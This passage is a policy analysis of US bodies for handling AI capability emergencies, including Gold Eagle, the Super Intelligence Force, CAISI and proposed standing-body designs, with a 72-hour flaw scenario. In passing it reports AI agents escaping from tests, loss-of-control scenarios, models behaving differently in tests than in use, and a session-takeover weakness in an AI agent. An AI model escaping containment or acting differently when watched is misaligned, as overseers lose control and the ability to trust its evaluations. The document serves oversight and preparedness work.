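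The last step is to tell the people who use the software. In July the administrators were still building a way to send out details of flaws without leaking them. An early leak would reveal a flaw to attackers before the hospitals had the fix, and an attacker with a good AI model may need only minutes to turn a description into a working attack.

It is unclear who runs Gold Eagle from day to day. Treasury houses the initiative, but CISA says it is helping to run it, and GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* describes it as working within CISA's existing VINCE platform. Gold Eagle helps sort reports when they first arrive through CISA's vulnerability disclosure programme. The JCDC's AI playbook already sent some reports there, so developers might notice little difference when submitting a report.

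The government's description of Gold Eagle also became narrower. In July the White House called it a new "operational model for cyber defense". By 14 August, CISA was describing it in a fact sheet as "a software capability" for taking in, validating and removing duplicates from AI-enabled reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The later description is more believable, given that an agency put Gold Eagle together in six weeks from existing resources.

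### Can Gold Eagle keep up?

The public evidence of results is thin. Officials said in July that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, and that AI was producing them on a scale they had not seen before. The launch statement gave no figures for flaws received or repaired. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse faced a serious test in October, when AI uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use. Governments and companies took their sites offline to install repairs. According to a letter of 17 November that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, CNN reported that up to 70% of the world's websites could be affected. Gold Eagle's response, if any, is not public. The shutdowns don't prove that it failed, since taking a website offline can be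 the safest way to repair it. But the clearinghouse had been running for three months by then, and according to the letter, the country's defences were still "not keeping pace".

Several experts had expected trouble on this scale. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has worked on vulnerability disclosure for many years, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center did not have the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could go unread for weeks or even months. Such delays would defeat the purpose of reporting, because the security firm Mandiant had found in March that attackers were exploiting flaws an average of a week before a patch existed. AI can help sort the reports, but a person still has to contact software makers who don't answer email.

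Gold Eagle will also cover only a small part of the problem. Dan Lorenc, who leads the security firm Chainguard, expected most people who find a flaw to keep reporting it directly to the software's maker, and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needed national coordination. Moussouris pointed out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicated searches only among participants. She thought that even stopping federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans would be an achievement.

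The clearinghouse also creates a new danger, because a database of serious unrepaired flaws is an obvious target for spies and criminals. An intruder could find flaws in hundreds of software projects without having to break into each one. But the centre has long handled secret flaws, and it is hard to compare reports without gathering some of them in one place.

Fewer people defend Treasury's leadership. Treasury had a reason to be involved early because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and it knows at least one threatened industry well. But flaws also turn up in hospital equipment and power stations, and Moussouris said that coordinating repairs was not Treasury's job and that it lacked the relationships to do so. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, which secures AI-written code, argued that Congress had already given this role to CISA, and that the government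 should restaff the agency and leave the rest to the private sector.

CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them, which is a fair reply to the fear of a government takeover. Stamos's alternative has its own weakness, because a software company may know exactly how to repair its product without knowing that a foreign government is attacking water utilities that use it. Lorenc, whose company runs its own coordination project, still thought government had an important job in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

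Nobody has to report to Gold Eagle or install what it recommends. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail on how the government would protect companies that came forward. He expected them to hesitate most to report flaws that have no fix yet, which are the ones officials most need to hear about early. In *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the law firm Steptoe listed legal privilege and the authority to report among the questions companies still had to work out. An official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the 2015 Information Sharing Act, which in early December was again days from expiring.

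Moussouris gave the most useful advice when she recommended recording a baseline now, so that people could later judge whether the clearinghouse had helped. The lack of such a baseline still hampers debate over the JCDC.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in a post on Truth Social. The name follows an executive order of 29 September that told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Four officials lead it, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*:

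- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology and research;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

Clayton has become the public face of the AI task force. Its leaders answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the members also include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

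The task force is to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Stan noted that the task force had no budget and no authority from Congress. But its members have the backing of large agencies, and direct access to the president could help a great deal if two departments disagreed in an emergency.

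Ferguson is in an awkward position because he is one of the officials now responsible for cooperation with OpenAI and Anthropic, while his commission is investigating both companies and the evaluator METR over the AI agents that escaped from tests. The victims of those break-ins deserve an investigation, and the commission exists to protect consumers. But the two companies had published the incidents themselves. CISA kept the JCDC separate from regulation to avoid this kind of conflict between cooperating with companies and investigating them. If Ferguson called a company, its lawyer would probably want to know whether he was calling to cooperate or to investigate.

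Shortly before the announcement, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with the president. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord has no penalties or timetable, so it mainly shows that the companies are willing to talk.

By early December the task force had little known output. On 12 November it discussed standards for AI developers and how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. The JCDC had asked companies in its playbook almost two years earlier to report attacks on AI systems, and it already takes tips about attacks of any kind through other channels.

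CISA's absence from the public plans drew criticism the day after the announcement, when Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen". The critics have a good case, because the task force must deal with infrastructure companies, among other groups, and no other agency has CISA's contacts across so many of their industries. Easterly had argued in May that CISA should work directly with AI labs, cloud providers and infrastructure operators to find and fix the most serious flaws, Axios reported.

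The White House's choice also has some merit. A weakened CISA could slow the task force down, and the intelligence agencies know more about what foreign governments can do with AI. CISA also still has a role in AI work, since it helps run Gold Eagle, co-wrote the October guidance on control incidents and signed the December warning about encryption. But those are working-level jobs, and if the task force decides at short notice that power companies need to act, it will need someone who knows which companies to call.

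Members of Congress have pressed the task force to involve more organizations. In October, senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for federal safety standards and more rigorous tests of whether models can escape a sealed environment, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). The November letter urged Clayton to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators, CISA, NIST and the national laboratories. CISA had brought together many of these groups for the JCDC's two AI exercises in 2024.

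### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government had been testing unreleased models for some time before the NSA received its new role. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it and narrowed its focus to demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

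In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let it test major new models before and after their public release, and work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. Testing before release lets the institute report weaknesses while the developer can still change the model, but the developer decides how to respond.

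This worked well in at least one case. In 2025 the centre's testers found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out computer tasks. Together they could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer session the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of receiving the report. Much like the JCDC's MathGPT example, this was a small technical problem and it was clear who had to fix it, but it shows that government testers can find weaknesses a leading developer has missed.

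CAISI's place in the new system is uncertain. Executive Order 14409 requires the agencies to consult NIST about the classified test and the voluntary framework, but it doesn't list NIST among the bodies the NSA's director must consult before making the final decision on covered models. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the blogger thezvi described the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies as fighting over who should control access to the strongest models. That is commentary, but such a dispute is plausible because the order gives the NSA a job close to one that CAISI was already doing.

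The NSA knows how real attackers work and can compare a model with secret foreign programmes, while CAISI can discuss its methods with academics and companies that have no security clearance, and can examine dangers unrelated to computers. A developer could reasonably want both to test its model, but it would be less happy to run two sets of tests in the same month for agencies that might disagree about the result.

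### A sharing centre that has yet to open

The third idea for working with developers, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security, predates Gold Eagle. The administration included it in its July 2025 AI action plan, which also promised more information sharing, risk evaluations and guidance for companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The centre would share information about threats linked to AI, as existing centres do for threats to industries such as water, finance and healthcare.

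Seven months later, the AI information-sharing center was still in development. In February 2026 Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said officials were considering several options and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. They had not decided how to divide leadership between government and industry, and they wanted to avoid duplicating something the private sector already had.

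There has been no public sign of an opening since. Mythos arrived two months after Andersen spoke, and the administration's attention moved to Gold Eagle, which does part of the same work, so Andersen's worry about duplication has become more reasonable. Still, Gold Eagle handles software flaws, and a sharing centre could handle other things, such as a new way to trick AI agents into sending money. Michael Daniel told CyberScoop that existing channels could probably carry some of this, because phishing done by AI may be no different from other phishing. He also acknowledged that AI might create a fundamentally different threat that would require new ways to share information.

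### How they compare with the JCDC

The table treats the order's framework for covered models separately from Gold Eagle, because different agencies lead them and they do different work.

| | JCDC | Gold Eagle | Covered-model framework | Super Intelligence Force | CAISI | Planned sharing centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Host** | CISA | Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | NSA, Treasury and CISA | White House | NIST | Homeland Security |
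| **Members** | 321 partner organisations in May 2024, plus agencies | Agencies, open source groups, infrastructure operators and other companies | Developers that volunteer | Senior officials | Developers that sign agreements | Undecided in February 2026 |
| **Subject** | Cyber threats and joint plans | Software flaws | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | AI policy and outreach | Testing and standards | Threats linked to AI |
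| **Legal basis** | Planning duty in the 2021 defence act | Executive order, section 2(d) | Executive order, section 3 | President's announcement | Agreements with each developer | White House action plan |
| **Access to unreleased models** | None known | Can use restricted models such as Mythos to find flaws | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None known | Yes, where an agreement allows it | None known |
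| **Power to compel developers** | None | None | None | None of its own, though its members' agencies have some | None | None planned |
| **Ready around the clock** | Permanent channels and past weekend work; present staffing unclear | Online intake; staffing outside office hours not public | Not public | No known arrangement | No known arrangement | Not open |

One clear improvement over the JCDC is that the newer bodies let officials examine a dangerous model before its release, which the JCDC's process did not allow. The JCDC is still the only one publicly known to have called rival companies together on a Saturday, although it had far more staff then.

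### Duplicated work, and work nobody has

The developer whose model breaks into waterworks software over a weekend could report the flaws through VINCE, tell the software's maker directly or post a warning in a JCDC channel. It could also turn to one of the new industry projects, which include Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Athena from Chainguard. Lorenc expected that every flaw would end up with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Nobody has published that flowchart, so the developer would have to decide for itself.

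This kind of duplication is annoying but does little harm. If two projects receive the same flaw, they waste some time, but one of them still gets it fixed. Overlap between the NSA and CAISI could do more harm, because a developer might receive two different answers about whether its model is dangerous. Outreach to infrastructure companies also overlaps, since the Super Intelligence Force, CISA, the JCDC and the new ANCHOR-CI councils all have reason to call the same water utility.

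Some of the most important work isn't assigned to any of these bodies. The NSA's threshold is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might fall below it. CAISI can test for that danger, but the order doesn't provide for a period of government access or a choice of trusted partners when the danger is biological. None of these bodies has a public procedure for a developer that finds its models are suddenly speeding up its own research. The developer could call Clayton's office, but the response would depend on who took the call.

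The framework also deals with developers one at a time. If three companies were within weeks of reaching the same capability, the NSA could examine all three models without telling any of the companies about the others. That protects trade secrets and avoids antitrust problems, but no office is publicly responsible for bringing the companies together.

AI also has no lead agency of the kind that banks or power companies have. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a recommendation in an August report that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA responsible for helping to protect models and data centres. The designation would give developers a regular partner in government and access to more federal services, but CISA would need more staff to do the job.

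Finally, government agencies and AI developers would have to practise responding together. The JCDC ran its last known AI exercise in September 2024, before Gold Eagle, the covered-model test or the Super Intelligence Force existed. Executive Order 14409 sets deadlines for reviewing grants and hiring specialists, but it does not require any agency to rehearse a response with the developers.

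## What would a standing body for capability emergencies need?

A standing body for capability emergencies would have to learn of a dangerous result while the model is still inside the company that trained it. Someone would then have to check the result, warn the people who can act on it and decide what happens to the model. The JCDC's way of spreading warnings is worth copying, but it cannot test a model, and nobody in it can delay a release. A wider JCDC.AI, a small cell of security-cleared staff and a body with powers from Congress could each fill some of these gaps, but each would get stuck at a different point.

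Researchers had been planning for such emergencies before 2026. O'Brien and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which proposes that developers report dangerous capabilities much as security researchers report software flaws. A "finder", usually the developer, tells a government coordinator, who sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders" who can act on them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three scenarios: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign theft of model weights, and users who bypass a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. Much of the later work concerns loss of control, but Gruetzemacher (2026) found that very little of it deals with what to do after control is lost.

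### Early warning from inside the labs

According to O'Brien and colleagues, a response can succeed only while attackers do not know about a capability or cannot obtain a model that has it. Both conditions can fail within weeks, so success depends heavily on how soon the developer alerts responders.

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much of the evidence can stay inside a developer. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite unsure of the figure and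 would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

An emergency body would badly want to know how much a developer's models speed up work on their successors, because that developer may reach the next dangerous capability sooner than outsiders expect. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason on safety grounds, since publishing ways to speed up research could lead to dangerous capabilities sooner. Redaction also serves the company's commercial interests, and the public cannot tell how much each reason counted. METR could still publish its main conclusions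 and say that Anthropic had made redactions.

Anthropic had already given the public a milder account than it gave METR. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's best estimate in the confidential version was just under a twofold speedup, and it acknowledged that the true figure could be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. The two accounts are consistent, but a reader of the public one would have been less worried.

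In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

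Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and on better terms than before. For a review published in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The company has since given METR "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Companies that signed the White House accord that autumn also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord has no penalties, so a developer with something to hide could still choose not to invite any.

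The JCDC has no equivalent of these evaluators. It waits for tips, which works for ransomware because a security firm that spots an intruder in someone else's network loses little by reporting it. Wasil and colleagues suggested that officials regularly interview developers' employees and that the government place auditors inside the companies, like resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also wanted a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency. In their loss-of-control scenario, several employees are alarmed by what their company is doing but don't know whom to contact.

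A hotline would be cheap, and the White House has taken steps towards one with China for reporting incidents, but engineers at American labs have no publicly known equivalent. Evaluators inside the company would be better, because the warning would not depend on one employee's courage. They would need permission to show the standing body privately whatever the developer redacts for the public.

### Protected disclosure

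The JCDC's colour labels and small groups would carry over with little change, but the law would not, because the 2015 Information Sharing Act fits the results of capability tests poorly. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to write a new law modelled on that Act, with protection for whistleblowers and companies that report.

A contract could serve as a stopgap without legislation. The Department of Homeland Security already signs information sharing agreements with companies and other agencies. A developer could agree to hand over complete test results, and the department could promise to keep them confidential, use them only for agreed purposes and follow a set procedure if someone broke the promise. The contract would bind only its signatories, so it could not stop a customer or shareholder from suing.

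The reporting form also needs work. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers send their test results, their plans for limiting the danger and details of the computing power they used in training. Developers would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because a thief could use these to build a competing system. The JCDC's AI playbook asks about architecture and training data, and a form for new capabilities could drop both questions.

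A tester may also keep quiet for fear of prosecution. If a model works out nuclear secrets, the person who prompted it could face criminal penalties for receiving or mishandling them, though the legal questions are new. Testers should be able to report the most frightening results without first hiring a lawyer.

### Technical assessment

Officials need to know within hours whether to believe a developer's report. The JCDC's analysts can examine malicious software, but there is no sign that they can test a frontier model. CAISI and the NSA can, so a standing body would need guaranteed access to their testers, including at weekends.

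Once one model has been checked for a capability, officials will ask whether other developers' models have it too. Several experts told O'Brien and colleagues that a test written for one company's model may not run easily on another's. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), added that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Developers and government testers would therefore have to agree on common tests, secure computers and terms of access before an emergency, and keep the tests up to date.

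The JCDC's practice of choosing participants for what they know about the problem suits this work. O'Brien and colleagues proposed something similar, with a lead agency for each type of danger: CISA for cyberattacks, the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. The coordinator would handle models that act autonomously, because no existing agency is clearly responsible for them. They also tentatively assigned CISA to AI that deceives people or manipulates politics, but it would be very hard to persuade Congress to accept this after the fight over the agency's work on disinformation.

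### A menu of responses

The options under the playbook's enhanced coordination all concern an attacker or a victim. O'Brien and colleagues offer a longer menu, which includes steps for when nobody has attacked yet:

- the developer can limit who uses the model, guard its weights more closely, or pause its training or release;
- agencies can have similar models tested, to learn whether the capability is already widespread;
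- infrastructure companies can use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses;
- companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run a model, or shut down one that misbehaves;
- companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders more strictly, if the danger is biological;
- officials can warn allies and tighten export controls.

An organisation can do most of these things alone once it knows about the danger, but deciding when to start is difficult. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has seen any signs of trouble. At level 1, signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products already in use, or several consistent research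 findings.

Agreed levels would work much like the phases in the JCDC's Ukraine plan, which are the part of its planning most worth copying. But the loss-of-control scale might not register an obedient model that can break into any bank. It also places warning signs seen only in the lab near the bottom, although that is when defenders have the most time. Capability emergencies need their own scale, one that allows the highest urgency level before anything has left the lab.

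China has gone further with written plans. Its authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and in September 2025 a national technical committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### Authority to decide

CISA deliberately gave the JCDC no authority over developers. The arrangement is tolerable while everyone wants the same thing, as they did with Log4j, but it fails when a developer wants to release a model that officials think is dangerous.

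O'Brien and colleagues propose referring the gravest cases, such as those that could kill hundreds of people or more, to the president and the National Security Council. The president could certainly reach a company's chief executive, but it is less clear what the government could then order the company to do. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline, and by December officials had reportedly rejected other models before release. The government therefore seems to have some power to stop a model, but no published standard for using that power, no time limit and no known route of appeal.

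In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes that Congress pass a law with five elements (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the overall pace of frontier development. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

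The waiting period would be the part most useful to an emergency body. Testers would have two or three months with each big advance before the next one arrived, so they might catch some problems before they became emergencies. Someone would still have to decide what to do on the day a test went badly.

Congress may take this up soon. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill, though the White House might resist it. Amodei's own proposal has been received coolly outside Anthropic, Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

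### Rehearsal

The JCDC knows how to run tabletop exercises and mostly needs to restart them. Wasil and colleagues wanted regular drills, with the plans revised to address any failures, and Somani and colleagues wanted developers to practise their internal procedures too.

RAND has been running a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and recommend a response to a crisis in frontier AI. The JCDC's exercises worked at a lower level, testing whether analysts and company staff could work together. A drill for a capability emergency should combine the two, because a tester's finding on Friday night may have to reach the cabinet by Saturday afternoon without losing the details that make it alarming. Lawyers should also take part, since they could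 stop the finding from reaching the cabinet.

### Three designs

**A wider JCDC.AI** would need the least new law. CISA would add capability reports to its playbook, borrow testers from CAISI and agree on triggers for enhanced coordination. This option would keep the JCDC's greatest asset, its contacts with hundreds of companies that run or protect infrastructure.

Making AI an official critical infrastructure sector could strengthen this design. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called for this in August. The sector would include developers, data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. A co-author told Johnson that CISA was the best choice to lead it because the agency already manages eight sectors and can coordinate across the government. Members of the sector could get incident response services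 and real-time threat intelligence, often free. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) had proposed designating only AI data centres and giving CISA more money and staff.

Designation would not oblige developers to tell officials anything, since sector partnerships are voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. Sector cybersecurity plans have also gone long out of date, and in June Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill to make CISA update them, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026). Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expected a turf war over who would lead on AI security. And ARI is mainly concerned with attacks on AI systems and the damage that would spread from them, whereas the danger in a capability emergency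 comes from a model that is working properly.

**A cleared cell** would be much smaller. Each leading developer would name a few people with security clearances, who would share a duty rota and a secure line with the NSA, CISA and CAISI. Contracts would protect what they disclose. The companies would also sign a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, so they could delay releases together in circumstances they had defined beforehand.

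Such a cell need not cost much. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a coordinator with 15 staff could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million, with most of the early reports coming from five to ten companies. That would pay for receiving and sorting reports, but not for the testing.

**A statutory body** would have powers that the other two lack. Congress would require developers to report certain results and give government testers access to their models, and it would let the head of the body delay a release for a limited time. O'Brien and colleagues preferred mandatory reporting to a purely voluntary system, and Amodei's proposals go further. Executive Order 14409 could not be the basis for such a body, because it rules out using its framework for mandatory licences or permits.

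### The first 72 hours

Suppose that at 6 pm on a Friday, testers at an AI developer discover that an unreleased model has found a serious flaw in a free program administrators use to log in to remote servers, and has written an attack that gets in without a password. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies run the program, and three volunteers maintain it. The developer doesn't plan to release its model for another month, but a rival has announced it will release a similarly capable model at 9 am on Tuesday.

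Under every design, the developer can, without any agency's approval, confirm the attack on an isolated machine, restrict access to the model and tell the three volunteers that evening. The table shows how the rest of the weekend might go.

| | Wider JCDC.AI | Cleared cell | Statutory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friday night** | The developer sends the flaw to CISA's disclosure service and phones its JCDC contact | The developer calls the duty officer, who brings the NSA, CISA and CAISI onto a secure line | The developer files a report, if the legal deadline is short enough |
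| **Saturday** | CISA opens a channel for about 20 companies, which look for ways to block the attack | Government testers reproduce the result and ask each rival separately to run the same test | The body's testers use their legal right of access to the developer's model, and require the rival to run the same test |
| **Sunday** | The volunteers finish a fix, and cloud companies try it out | Members start the delay they agreed in advance, while CISA works with the volunteers on the fix | The head of the body orders a ten-day delay for any model that can find the flaw |
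| **Monday** | CISA publishes the fix and orders civilian agencies to install it | CISA publishes the fix and issues the same order | CISA does the same, and the rival asks a court to suspend the delay |
| **Where it stalls** | On the rival's release | On anyone outside the cell | On the deadline, the evidence and the court |

The wider JCDC.AI handles the repair well. Cloud companies can protect many customers before the fix is public, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the report of the flaw if the Act is in force at the time. But the developer's lawyer may delete the sentence saying that a model found the flaw in an hour, because the Act may not protect that information. Without that sentence, the 20 companies would spend Saturday working on what looks like an ordinary bug.

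Even if CISA knows all the facts, it can only describe the danger to the rival and ask it to wait. The two developers cannot safely promise each other anything about release dates. If the rival releases its model on Tuesday, its customers may be able to use it to find another flaw that the weekend's fix doesn't cover.

The cleared cell can deal with the release because government agencies act as intermediaries between the competitors. Each developer runs the test and reports its results only to the government, so neither learns the other's results. If a section 708 agreement is already in force and covers this case, the members can then delay together and have a defence against antitrust claims. If they haven't signed one, starting on Saturday would be far too late to put it in place.

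The cell's weak point is that it depends on people and companies it does not control. The volunteers who have to write the fix have no security clearances, and neither do most of the hospital IT staff who have to install it. If an official classifies the whole report on Friday night, the cell could spend Sunday working out what it may tell them. The members should agree beforehand that the flaw stays unclassified and that only details of the model's abilities may be secret. The cell also cannot hold back a rival that never joined, or a member that decides the delay costs too much.

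Only the statutory body can make an unwilling rival wait, but how well it works depends heavily on how Congress writes the law. O'Brien and colleagues cite two precedents for reporting deadlines, one hour for incidents at federal agencies and 72 hours for cyber incidents at infrastructure companies. With a 72-hour deadline, the developer could lawfully wait until 6 pm on Monday to report, 15 hours before the rival's release. The body would then have one night to test the rival's model, and without a test it would have little evidence to show a judge. A law that let the body delay any model posing a "serious risk", without defining the term, would be easier for the rival to challenge than one that allowed a short delay tied to a specific test result.

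None of the legal powers would get the fix into a hospital any sooner. The cell and the statutory body would both have to rely on CISA, the JCDC and Gold Eagle to do that.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar scenario with a good outcome. The government and the developer use the model to find and repair flaws across several industries. When an adversary builds a comparable model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. A one-year lead looks generous in 2026, and the rival in the case above is four days behind.

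### Objections to a standing body

Large companies could capture any of these designs, because they employ most of the experts. They might push for rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a member of the White House task force, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The cleared cell is the most exposed to this, since its members would help write the tests that determine whose model has to wait. The risk would be smaller if the tests applied only to models with dangerous abilities, whatever the size of the company, and if infrastructure operators and independent evaluators had a say in writing them. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which would be a good rule for the government's advisers too. Some risk would remain, because officials who depend on five companies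 for information will find it hard to overrule them.

Collusion is easier to guard against. Developers can report to the government separately, without discussing prices, customers or launch dates, and every joint delay can end automatically unless an official renews it. O'Brien and colleagues suggested a limited antitrust safe harbour for safety information. They based it on a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that sharing cyber threat information would not usually raise antitrust concerns. They conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because information about what a rival's model can do is often itself commercially sensitive.

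A leak could do harm even without technical details, since attackers would learn that the capability exists. The best protection is to give each group only the information it needs. In the 72-hour case, the volunteers need details of the flaw but not the model's test scores, while the officials who decide on the release need the scores but not a working attack. The JCDC already shares information this way, though it would need much stricter security for a model that can break into servers.

 

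Government misuse is harder to rule out, because an agency such as the NSA could exploit a flaw it hears about early instead of helping to fix it. In the case above, the developer tells the volunteers on Friday evening, no later than it tells any agency, so the government cannot keep the flaw secret for its own use. That should be a fixed rule, but it would not work for flaws with no quick repair, such as the encryption weaknesses of December 2026. For those, an inspector with the right clearances would have to check afterwards how agencies had used the information. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, developers would also want a legal ban on using their warnings against them in purchasing decisions.

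False alarms may be the most common problem. If the law is vague, companies that fear punishment for silence will report everything. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material, as a warning about receiving too many reports. They suggested marking reports from trusted evaluators so that staff read those first. The response should also match the evidence. A single alarming test could justify a phone call and tighter security around the model, which take little effort and are easy to undo, but a delay should require that someone else reproduce the result first.

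Several experts warned O'Brien and colleagues that small gains can add up to a crisis without any one of them setting off an alarm, so a body that watches only for sudden jumps could miss it. A threshold would also be hard to set. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different methods of analysis, Bot Mutiny reported, so whether a trigger set at "twice as fast" went off would depend on the method the analysts chose. Crossing such a threshold should bring in more testers, and the decision to delay a model should rest on what they find it can do.
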